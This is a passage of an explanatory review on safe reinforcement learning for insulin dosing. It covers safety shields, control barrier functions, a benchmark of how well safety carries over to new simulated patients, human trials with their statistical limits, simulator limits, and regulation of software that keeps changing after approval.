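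The threshold for the extreme penalty also affects what the agent learns. If glucose stays between 10 and 1,000 mg/dL throughout training, the replay buffer contains no example of the −100,000 penalty, and the critics learn about low glucose only from the much milder Magni penalties. As the weight falls towards zero, the patient increasingly depends on an agent with no direct experience of the outcome the penalty is meant to prevent. A developer could start the extreme penalty at 54 or 70 mg/dL, but it would change the agent's policy only after the agent crossed that line or learned from simulated crossings.

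### Correcting the model as well

In the preprint, Tian and colleagues list the need for a reasonably accurate patient model as a limitation. They suggest updating the model's parameters from the patient's readings, but warn that a program that treats every parameter as unknown would have only a few observations to estimate them all from.

This problem is easier if the controller starts from a population model, as the Bayesian methods do. The controller could then require each dose to be safe for every plausible version of the patient. In the mismatch test, those versions would include, from the start, patients in whom insulin fades slowly. The first doses would be smaller, and some patients would spend longer with high glucose. As readings arrived, the controller could relax its limits without handing control to an unconstrained agent.

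The agent would still be useful, because updating the parameters cannot correct equations that have the wrong form. But it would start from a better controller, so its advantage over that controller would probably be smaller than in the published tests, where the patient model stayed wrong throughout.

Later work on glucose has also tried to learn the forecast. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) proposes a controller called TSODE, meant to prevent overdoses before meals and stacked correction doses. It combines an RL agent with a neural ordinary differential equation, a model in which a neural network supplies the rates of change that a pharmacologist would otherwise write as equations. The agent explores by Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible estimate of each action's value and picks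 the action with the highest estimate. As with other neural networks, the neural differential equation's forecast may be unreliable at doses the patient has never received.

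## Checking each dose against a forecast before it is given

A shield checks the policy's dose against a safety bound before it reaches the patient, a check that RL-AR never makes on its final, mixed dose. According to *Follow the STARs* (2025), a shield treats the policy as a black box and overrides it only to prevent a violation. A developer can therefore add a shield to a finished policy without retraining it.

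Suppose a policy picks at random among three insulin doses. A forecaster predicts the lowest glucose that would follow each dose, and the shield requires that prediction to be at least 80 mg/dL. The shield can block the dose that fails, or only penalise it, here by dividing its weight in the random choice by about 148.

| Dose (units) | Policy's probability | Forecast low (mg/dL) | Probability after blocking | Probability after penalising |
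|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 140 | 28.6% | 28.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 95 | 71.4% | 71.2% |
| 4 | 30% | 62 | 0% | 0.3% |

TSODE, the glucose controller from Liu and colleagues, instead cuts the dose to the largest one that passes. In the example, that would be about 2.9 units if the forecast changes evenly between 2 and 4 units. TSODE also subtracts a safety margin from its forecast, large enough to cover a chosen share of its past errors. This technique, conformal prediction, works only if future errors resemble past ones, which they may not when a patient develops a fever.

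Model mismatch is still a problem with a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which introduced shields to RL, says the method's main downside is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. The paper argues that this need is unavoidable when the allowed actions depend on the state.

### Fixed rules and forecasts

The simplest shields need no forecast, such as insulin pumps that stop delivery when glucose is low. Other pumps stop it earlier, when they predict that glucose will become low. medwireNews' *Predictive insulin-suspend algorithm cuts hypoglycemia without consequent hyperglycemia* (2018) reports a randomised trial of a predictive pump, which 102 people with type 1 diabetes completed. Their glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 3.1% of the time on the predictive pump, compared with 4.5% on a pump that had a sensor but no predictive algorithm, a difference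 of about 20 minutes a day. The trial did not compare stopping insulin on a forecast with stopping it at a fixed threshold, so it doesn't show which works better.

Stopping delivery at a threshold can be too late. In the first example of insulin stacking, both doses were already in the body when glucose reached 70 mg/dL, and they would have lowered it to 59 mg/dL even if the pump had stopped delivery at that point.

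A forecast could have prevented the second dose only if it extended far enough ahead. Two hours after that dose, the patient's glucose would still have been 118 mg/dL, and it would not have fallen to 80 for almost five hours. A shield with a two-hour horizon would therefore have allowed the dose, even with a perfect forecast. Insulin's effect fades slowly in this simulated patient, so the horizon needed is longer than for many people, but it always has to match how long the drug acts.

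### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits how fast a patient can approach a safety bound. The designer chooses a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the bound, such as h = G − 70 for glucose, and requires

h' ≥ −κh

where κ is a positive constant. If κ is 0.02 per minute, glucose may fall by at most 2 mg/dL per minute at 170, but only by 0.2 at 80. As long as the condition holds, glucose can approach 70 but never cross it. At each step, the controller gives the dose closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies the condition.

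Insulin's delay makes this harder. In the three-equation model, the current dose doesn't affect how fast glucose is falling now, and by the time glucose is falling too fast, no dose can slow it. So the designer has to extend the condition to higher derivatives of glucose. The dose first appears in the third derivative, where its effect depends on p3, a parameter that differs between patients.

In *Glycemic Safety Tube*, Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026) criticise barrier functions and model predictive control (MPC) for relying on accurate patient-specific models. One response is to make the safety condition hold for a range of patients. *Safe Glucose Regulation in Artificial Pancreas Systems via Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies this kind of robust design to insulin delivery.

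Singh and colleagues instead raise insulin delivery as glucose moves up through a permitted range. They prove that this keeps glucose in that range for every patient whose parameters lie within known limits, provided that meals and estimation errors are also bounded. A pump cannot withdraw insulin, so their proof holds only if, near the lower limit, the body raises glucose faster than the remaining insulin lowers it. Tian and colleagues' simulated patient could never meet this condition, because nothing in its equations raises glucose after a fall.

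### Eight algorithms, each trained on one patient

Kwon, Lamp and Feng presented *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026. They asked whether a policy that is safe for the patient it trained on is also safe for other patients, and whether a shield helps if it isn't.

The simulator covers type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump and type 2 without one. Each type includes children, adolescents and adults, with ten simulated patients per group. Every five minutes, the policy recommends a dose of insulin and an amount of carbohydrate to eat, while background insulin stays fixed. The policy's 14 inputs include glucose, its trend, the insulin still active, and the time and size of the next scheduled meal.

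The eight algorithms try to earn reward while keeping expected safety cost below a limit. Kwon and colleagues trained each algorithm on patient 1 in each group for 5 million steps, equivalent to almost 48 years of treatment, with a reset after each simulated day. They then tested the policies on patients 2 to 10 for seven days without further training.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Change (points) |
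|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.4 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 |

PCPO controlled glucose badly in every patient, so its small gain is not evidence of safety in new patients. The other seven algorithms lost an average of 10.4 percentage points of time in range, or about two and a half hours a day. All seven had met the researchers' targets on the training patient (more than 80% time in range and a risk index below 5) but missed both on new patients.

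### Does training on one patient enlarge the gap?

A policy trained on only one patient probably won't learn how patients differ, even if its inputs contain clues. Kwon and colleagues trained on one patient because data on individual patients are scarce and to stop the policies from memorising many patients' parameters. But a developer with a population model can generate as many virtual patients as needed, as Maier did for paclitaxel, so few would train on just one.

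The benchmark has no policy trained on several patients, so it cannot show how much of the gap comes from this choice. De Carlo and colleagues' givinostat study gives a hint. Their shared agent, trained on many virtual patients, had poor results, but these carried over to new patients, in whom it caused severe toxicity about as often as in those it had trained on.

Some of the gap may also come from the choice of patient 1. If the first patient in each group happens to be easy to control, any policy would do worse on the other nine. Training a separate policy on each test patient would show the best result each algorithm could achieve for that patient, but the benchmark doesn't include this comparison.

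### A forecast that adapts by reweighting

The shield in the benchmark needs a forecast for patients the policy has never met. Its forecaster, BA-NODE, is a neural differential equation with several learned sets of dynamics. Each set predicts how glucose will change over the next two hours, and the program combines the predictions with weights chosen for the patient. It finds the weights that minimise

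Σ (observed change − weighted forecast)² + λ Σ w²

over stretches of the patient's own recent history.

Suppose there are two sets of dynamics, A and B. For one past stretch, A predicted a glucose fall of 40 mg/dL and B a fall of 10, and the patient's actual fall was 30. For another, A predicted 20 and B predicted 30, and the actual fall was 20. Ignoring the λ term, weights of 0.7 for A and 0.2 for B fit both stretches exactly. If A now predicts a fall of 60 after a proposed dose and B predicts 20, the forecast for this patient is a fall of 0.7 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 46 mg/dL.

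This takes one short calculation and no retraining, so it suits a device. But when there is little evidence, the λ term pulls the weights towards zero, and a forecast with zero weights ignores the dose. A Bayesian prior would instead pull the forecast towards a typical patient's response.

The weights are partly specific to each patient. On a scale where 1 means identical proportions, a patient's weights from one stretch had an average similarity of 0.88 to that patient's mean weights and 0.07 to other patients' means. Yet personal weights reduced the average forecast error by only 1 to 10% compared with fixed weights for each diabetes type. In children with type 1 diabetes, for example, the error fell from 31.1 to 30.0 mg/dL. The fixed weights were averages over the test patients, so fixed weights averaged over other people might have done worse.

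It is unclear from the appendix whether the forecaster was trained on data from the test patients, numbered 2 to 10. It was trained on 15 days of simulated glucose per age group and evaluated on another 5 days, which separates the data by day but not necessarily by patient. If the training data included the test patients, the forecaster was trained on information that the policies lacked, and some of the shield's benefit would come from that extra data. A fair comparison would give the policies the same data.

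This question matters more because the reported errors differ. The main results give an average forecast error of 2.8 mg/dL, but the appendix's test of personal weights gives 8 to 30 mg/dL, depending on the group. The appendix test used an "unseen test set", which could mean new patients or only new days. Kwon and colleagues don't explain why the errors differ. The main test may have used patients from the training data, while the appendix test did not.

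### What the 80 mg/dL threshold guarantees

The shield flags a dose if the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL, although the clinical limit is 70. The 10 mg/dL between them is a margin for forecast error, and the safety theorem shows what it achieves. It assumes that

P(the forecast never exceeds actual glucose by more than ε, at any time up to the horizon) ≥ 1 − α

If the shield's threshold is 70 + ε, any dose it permits keeps glucose at or above 70 up to the horizon with probability at least 1 − α.

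The theorem holds because a permitted dose has a forecast that never drops below 80, so if the forecast is at most 10 too high, actual glucose never drops below 70. For example, if a dose has a forecast low of 82 and the forecast is 10 too high, the real low is 72, which is safe. If the forecast is 15 too high, the real low is 67, and the theorem does not apply.

α is therefore critical, but Kwon and colleagues never give it a value. They set the margin at roughly twice the forecaster's typical error in the main test. The next table gives estimates of how often a forecast would stay within the margin at a single moment if its errors followed a bell curve centred on zero.

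| Forecast test | Average error (mg/dL) | Chance of being at most 10 mg/dL too high |
|---|---|---|
| Main results | 2.8 | 99.8% |
| Adults, type 2 with pump | 8.1 | 84% |
| Adults, type 1 | 12.8 | 73% |
| Children, type 1 | 30.0 | 60% |

The theorem requires the forecast to stay within the margin throughout the horizon, so the chances of meeting its condition are lower still. With errors as large as those in the last row, a 10 mg/dL margin provides little protection.

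Even with a small α, the risk of failure adds up over repeated doses. The simulator allows eight doses of insulin a day, so an α of 1% would permit an average of one failure every 12 or 13 days.

The assumption also has to hold in each situation, including unusual ones. Suppose a developer measures α as 5% on average, and the shield then checks 100 doses that would all take glucose to 68 mg/dL. It might stop 95 of them, but the five it permits would all be unsafe. An average α limits how many dangerous doses get through, but it doesn't give each permitted dose a 95% chance of being safe.

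### Where the shield departs from the theorem

The theorem covers only doses that pass the check, but the shield can also let through doses that fail it. It subtracts a penalty of 5, 10 or 15, tuned for each algorithm, from the logarithm of a flagged dose's weight. A penalty of 5 divides the weight by 148, as in the opening example. If the policy gives an unsafe dose a probability of 90% and a safe one 10%, a penalty of 5 leaves the unsafe dose with a 5.7% chance of being chosen. A penalty of 15 leaves it with a chance of about one in 360,000. A developer could eliminate this remaining chance by blocking the dose.

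The shield also runs forecasts for only the policy's most probable insulin doses, each combined with every available meal size. It does not check less probable doses, so they become relatively more likely when it penalises the doses it does check.

The published rule has another weakness when glucose is high. The shield gives a dose the same penalty whether its forecast goes too low or too high. At 250 mg/dL, every forecast starts above the upper limit, so every checked dose is penalised equally, including one that would later cause low glucose. Equal penalties don't change how the doses rank, so the check no longer separates safe doses from dangerous ones. If the code follows this description, the shield is weakest at high glucose, when the policy has most reason to give a large dose.

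Between 60 and 80 mg/dL, the shield does not use its forecast. At 75, every forecast starts below the threshold, so every dose would fail the check. Kwon and colleagues also found that small forecast errors in this range led to repeated, unnecessary advice to eat, so they chose to rely on the policy there instead. The simulator still blocks insulin below 70, with or without a shield. Between 70 and 80, a separate rule discourages all but the two lowest dose levels, but no forecast checks whether a small dose is safe. Below 60, the shield advises 15 grams of carbohydrate and penalises any insulin.

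The program also cannot make a forecast until it has enough of the patient's history, so only fixed rules apply before then. A new patient therefore has no personalised check at the start of treatment, when the policy's errors are hardest to anticipate.

### Gains by diabetes type

Despite these gaps, the shield usually improved control. The averages in this table are over all eight algorithms.

| Diabetes type | Average change in time in range (points) | Range | Algorithms with more variable glucose |
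|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | +4.5 | −0.2 to +8.1 | 0 of 8 |
| Type 2 with pump | +7.8 | +2.0 to +14.2 | 2 of 8 |
| Type 2 without pump | +4.4 | +0.7 to +11.8 | 3 of 8 |

The paper's abstract highlights gains of 13 to 14% for PPO-Lag and CPO, but these occurred only in type 2 diabetes with a pump. For type 1, the paper gives an average gain of 6.08 points, which matches its table only if you leave out CUP and PCPO, the two algorithms that got slightly worse.

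The seven algorithms that had controlled the training patient well lost about 10 points on new patients. The shield recovered about 6 of those points, a little over half, on average across the three types.

In type 2 diabetes without a pump, the shield made glucose more variable under PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag, raising the coefficient of variation by 4.4 to 5.5 points. Kwon and colleagues suggest that this happens because eating on the shield's advice raises glucose suddenly. The added variability is acceptable for preventing severe low glucose, but a better shield would stop the earlier dose so that no rescue was needed.

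The main tests also assume that patients always follow the advice. When simulated patients accepted only half the recommendations, the shield still added 1.9 to 5.0 points. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried several penalties for each algorithm and reported the one with the highest time in range.

### When fixed rules did better

Kwon and colleagues also tested a shield made only of fixed rules. It forces the patient to eat below 70 mg/dL, blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, and forces a dose above 250 unless at least 2 units are still active. The results for CPO in type 1 diabetes show the trade-off:

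| Measure | No shield | Fixed rules | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 81.7% | 82.7% | 86.9% |
| Low-glucose events | 12.4% | 1.8% | 5.5% |
| High-glucose events | 0.3% | 7.1% | 0.2% |
| Risk index | 4.8 | 6.0 | 3.2 |

In 21 of 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type, the fixed rules led to fewer low-glucose events than the forecast shield. They led to more time in range in only one combination, which used the poorly trained PCPO. A forecast shield mostly chooses among doses the policy already favours, so it can do little to improve a bad policy's dosing, while fixed rules can override the policy completely.

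Kwon and colleagues conclude that forecasts are better overall, partly because the risk index was usually lower with them. But an hour at 54 mg/dL scores the same on that index as an hour at about 232, whereas on the Magni function, which Tian and colleagues used, it scores the same as an hour at about 368. For a patient prone to seizures from low glucose, the lower rate of low glucose under the fixed rules could matter more than the forecasts' better average.

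The comparison doesn't isolate the value of forecasting either. The fixed rules have the patient eat when glucose falls to 70 mg/dL, while the forecast shield does so only at 60, which could explain much of the difference in low-glucose events. The fixed rules also force insulin at high glucose, and Kwon and colleagues attribute many of the later glucose swings to those doses. A shield could combine the forecast with eating at 70 mg/dL and leave out the forced insulin, but the benchmark did not test this.

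## Evidence from trials in people

Most results so far come from simulated patients or stored records. Trials in people are fewer and smaller. Some test an RL policy that its developers fixed before use, and others test controllers that adapt to the patient without RL. Evidence is scarcest for RL that keeps learning while it treats the patient, which is when exploration could do harm.

### A fixed RL policy with a doctor's veto

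Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested an RL policy that recommended insulin doses for 16 hospital patients in Shanghai. They trained the system, RL-DITR, on the records of inpatients with type 2 diabetes. A neural network learned to predict each patient's glucose, and the policy learned by trying doses and using the network to predict their effects. The training also penalised doses that differed from those the doctors had given.

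The predictions had an average error of 41 mg/dL on an external test set, so they would make a poor shield. The reward also measured safety poorly, because it reached its minimum at any glucose below 70 mg/dL. Training therefore penalized a reading of 40 no more than a reading of 69. With the standard form of the risk formula, any reading above about 219 would receive the same penalty.

Safety in the trial depended heavily on the doctors. The doctor in charge reviewed the recommendations twice a day and could reject any of them. Doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. Treatment started from the patients' existing insulin regimen and lasted up to five days, with standard meals and no scheduled exercise.

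| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean finger-prick glucose | 200 mg/dL | 155 mg/dL |
| Time in range | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 37.5% | 13.6% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.2% | 1.3% |

No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, defined as a reading below about 40 mg/dL or an episode that required another person's help.

The improvement is large, but the trial had no control group. These patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control, so it would probably have fallen with any competent treatment. When Wang and colleagues calculated how many patients they needed, they assumed that doctors adjusting insulin would lower mean glucose by about 45 mg/dL. RL-DITR lowered it by the same amount. The trial shows that the system can work on a ward under supervision, but not that RL improved on ordinary care.

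A trial by several of the same researchers did have a control group. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomised 149 inpatients with type 2 diabetes to five days of dosing by either an AI system or senior doctors. They don't describe the system as RL, so the trial is evidence for supervised AI dosing in general. Time in range was 76.4% with the AI system and 73.6% with the doctors. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse with the AI system to 8.0 points better. Patients dosed by the AI system could therefore plausibly spend up to 39 fewer minutes in range per day. That 2.7-point difference was within the 6-point margin the researchers had set in advance.

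Neither group had any severe hypoglycaemia. The doctors in both groups were not allowed to use the continuous glucose readings to choose doses, and senior doctors who could use them might have been harder to match.

In this trial, doctors accepted 752 of the AI system's 760 recommendations. Their veto may still have been necessary, because preventing one overdose could matter more than accepting hundreds of sensible doses. Patients never received the rejected doses, so both trials measured the safety of the software and the doctor together.

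Some RL systems have gone through "human validation" without dosing any patients. *GLUCOSE*, the system in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, learned from the records of 5,228 patients. On records from 649 others, its average dosing error was 1.90 units, compared with 2.24 for clinicians. Clinicians also rated its recommendations. Such validation is a useful check before a trial, but it can't show how patients' glucose would respond to the recommended doses.

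Outside diabetes, researchers tested RL for propofol anaesthesia in volunteers in 2014, but volunteers don't have the illnesses and surgery that make anaesthesia harder to control.

### Controllers that adapt without RL

Adaptive controllers without RL have stronger evidence, including randomised trials lasting months. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses* (Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025) studied 84 adults with type 1 diabetes who injected insulin several times a day. Half used an app that recommended new background and mealtime doses each week, based on the past seven days of glucose readings. The other half used the same app as a non-adaptive dose calculator.

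The main outcome was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. After 12 weeks, it fell from 8.6% to 8.1% with the adaptive system and from 8.6% to 8.5% without it. The estimated benefit was 0.40 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.75). No one in either group had severe hypoglycaemia or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood caused by too little insulin.

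Participants could override the system's advice, and did so for 41 of its 504 recommendations. The trial's clinical team also had to approve any change that brought the total adjustment since the start or the last approval to more than 30%. The team approved all 50 such changes without modification.

The system moved doses in different directions for different people. By the last week, it had raised both background and mealtime insulin in 29% of participants and lowered both in 26%. In the rest, it had raised one and lowered the other. Average insulin use did not differ between the trial's two groups, so the benefit can't have come from giving everyone more insulin.

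The result leaves some doubt about why HbA1c improved. Glucose sensors showed no difference between the groups in time in range, although Kobayati and colleagues suggest the trial may have been too small to detect one. The control group received no weekly recommendations, so the trial can't separate the value of the Bayesian method from the value of adjusting doses every week. Three earlier randomised trials of similar advisers, with 37 to 80 participants each, found no improvement in glucose control.

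*Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* describes a longer 2020 trial of adaptive advice in 108 insulin pump users aged 10 to 21. Over six months, automated dose adjustments were no worse than physicians' adjustments by the trial's criteria. The developers did not fully disclose the algorithm, so it is hard to apply the result to other systems.

The bionic pancreas is an insulin pump system that needs only the patient's body weight to start, then adapts and makes every dosing decision itself. Users announce meals but don't count carbohydrates. *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, a Dutch congress report, describes 90 people aged 6 to 71 who used it for 13 weeks after 13 weeks of standard care. Their HbA1c, average glucose and time below 70 mg/dL all fell, although the fall in low glucose was statistically significant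 only in children.

One adult had two episodes of severe hypoglycaemia during standard care and two more on the bionic pancreas. One child developed ketoacidosis on the device because the infusion set, the tubing that delivers insulin, failed. The study compared two periods in the same people, so other changes over time could have contributed to the improvement. Still, it was a much more demanding test of autonomous dosing than a five-day trial in which a doctor approves each recommendation.

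There is also evidence for other drugs, though from systems that did not use RL. Liu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, randomised 180 surgical patients and found that automatic adjustment of propofol controlled the depth of anaesthesia better than manual adjustment. For metastatic breast cancer, Ribba cites MODEL1, an early-phase trial that used a patient model to personalise the dosing of two chemotherapy drugs and reported a better balance between benefit and toxicity.

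### How much a trial without serious harm can show

A trial with no serious events may simply have been too small to see one. Suppose each patient has a probability p of a serious event during the trial. If patients are independent, the probability that none of n patients has an event is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit for p is the value that makes this probability 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is approximately

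p = 3/n

This is the rule of three. For the 16 patients in the RL-DITR trial, it gives a limit of 3/16, or about 19%. The approximation is slightly too high for such a small group, and the exact limit is 17%.

| System | Patients | Length | Patients with severe hypoglycaemia | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-DITR | 16 | Up to 5 days | 0 | 17% |
| AI system in Ying and colleagues' trial | 75 | 5 days | 0 | 3.9% |
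| Weekly Bayesian adviser | 42 | 12 weeks | 0 | 6.9% |
| Bionic pancreas | 90 | 13 weeks | 1 | 5.2% |

One patient using the bionic pancreas had an event, so the limit for that device comes from the corresponding calculation for one event. These limits are the highest risks that are reasonably plausible given the trial results, and the true risks may be far lower.

Each limit also applies only to the length of its trial. Even with 75 patients, a five-day trial can't rule out a 4% risk every five days. If that risk were independent from one five-day period to the next, about 95% of patients would have an event within a year of treatment.

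A trial would need about 300 patients with no events to lower the upper limit to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. Showing that a system is no more dangerous than ordinary care is even harder. If 1% of patients have a serious event under ordinary care, a trial needs about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%.

Following the same few people for longer gives limited information about everyone else, so researchers can't make up for having few patients by counting each day as a separate patient. In the bionic pancreas study, for example, all four episodes of severe hypoglycaemia happened to the same adult.

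The limits also don't cover patients whom a trial excluded. For example, Ying and colleagues excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, many of whom could respond unusually to insulin.

Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, reviewed seven randomised trials and concluded that the evidence suggests these systems are safe. I think the trials were too small and short to support that conclusion for rare harms; one had only six participants. The review lists only trials from China, the United States, the United Kingdom and Spain, so it also appears to have missed Kobayati and colleagues' trial in Canada.

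### RL that keeps learning on the patient

The closest candidate is a trial by Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues (2024), reported in *Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises*. High-fat meals require more insulin and meals followed by aerobic exercise require less, but the right adjustment differs from person to person. Their system uses RL to personalise these adjustments for people with type 1 diabetes.

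This proof-of-concept trial doesn't establish that an RL agent can safely explore the full range of insulin doses in one patient. Adjusting the dose for two kinds of meal is also a much smaller problem than controlling all of a patient's insulin. *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes*, a review from June 2026, still describes RL for mealtime dosing as an emerging research tool.

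Another system was evaluated on its advice rather than on patient outcomes. *Advanced decision support system for individuals with diabetes on multiple daily injections* (2024) used Q-learning to track how a person's mealtime and correction doses should change. The paper compared the system's recommendations with an endocrinologist's for two people over 16 weeks. The two agreed fully on 89% of the settings for meals and 76% of those for corrections. For 23 other people, the system's advice fully matched the actual changes to mealtime doses 62% of the time.

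Agreement with an expert is reassuring when the expert is right, but it can't show whose advice was better when the two disagreed. The learning period also matters, because a real patient would have to get through its first weeks safely. In the same study's simulation, virtual patients who started from deliberately poor settings spent 9% of the first week below 72 mg/dL, and this fell to 1.9% only by the eighth week.

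Other developers are still preparing for a first trial. *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested an adviser called ABBA on simulated patients with type 1 and type 2 diabetes, and concluded that the results justify a first trial in humans. No trial described here shows how often an RL agent causes serious harm while it learns on a patient. Even if a pilot study of 20 patients saw no serious harm, the upper confidence limit on the rate of such harm would be about 14%.

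### What the diabetes simulator can establish

Many of these projects rely on the UVA/Padova simulator, named after the universities of Virginia and Padua. According to *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the simulator models glucose regulation, the absorption of meals and injected insulin, the glucose sensor and the pump. It also includes a set of virtual patients with type 1 diabetes.

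The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal testing of insulin controllers before trials in people. *A Personalized and Adaptive Insulin Bolus Calculator* calls the simulator "FDA-approved", but "accepted" is more accurate. Simulator results can support a request to begin a human trial, but the FDA's decision does not mean that a controller that does well in the simulator is safe for patients.

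Simulation is most useful for finding bad controllers. If a controller repeatedly causes severe hypoglycaemia in plausible virtual patients, its developers have good reason to stop before a trial. They can also test two controllers on exactly the same patients and meals, which is impossible in people, or simulate thousands of unusually sensitive patients.

A good result in a simulator is weaker evidence, because the simulator contains only the problems its designers included. The child's ketoacidosis on the bionic pancreas came from a failed infusion set. In Kobayati and colleagues' trial, one person had prolonged high glucose because their insulin had spoiled. A simulator that models only how the body responds to working insulin would miss both problems.

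Spoiled insulin could also cause a controller that learns to give an overdose later, like the missed tablets described earlier. The controller would raise the dose to compensate, and the higher dose would be too large once the patient opened a fresh vial.

Sensors can also give a controller misleading readings that a simulator may not reproduce. Some participants in Kobayati and colleagues' trial wore two types of glucose sensor at once. The study's sensor, which participants had to scan, recorded more low readings and fewer high ones than the real-time sensor on the same person. A controller trained with one sensor could therefore dose differently with another, even if the patient had not changed.

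Developers can add such failures to a simulator once they know about them. Trials in people are still needed to find failures nobody thought to include and to learn how doctors and patients respond to the system's advice.

### Rules for software that changes after approval

Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has given US regulators a way to approve a controller that will keep changing. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make to a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

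The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats high-risk AI systems that continue to learn similarly. A change does not count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment, if the provider specified it in advance and documented it for the initial assessment.

This kind of plan is easier to write for a Bayesian controller than for an RL agent. The formula a Bayesian controller uses to update its estimate of the patient can stay the same, so a regulator can test it in advance on many kinds of patient. An RL agent changes the dosing rule itself, and its developer may not be able to predict the rule it will learn.

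The developer could instead specify limits that learning can't change, such as a maximum dose, a maximum daily increase and a shield. In the plan, the developer could also specify when a person has to approve a change, as Kobayati and colleagues did with their 30% threshold. A regulator could then test whether the limits keep patients safe even when the agent learns a bad policy.
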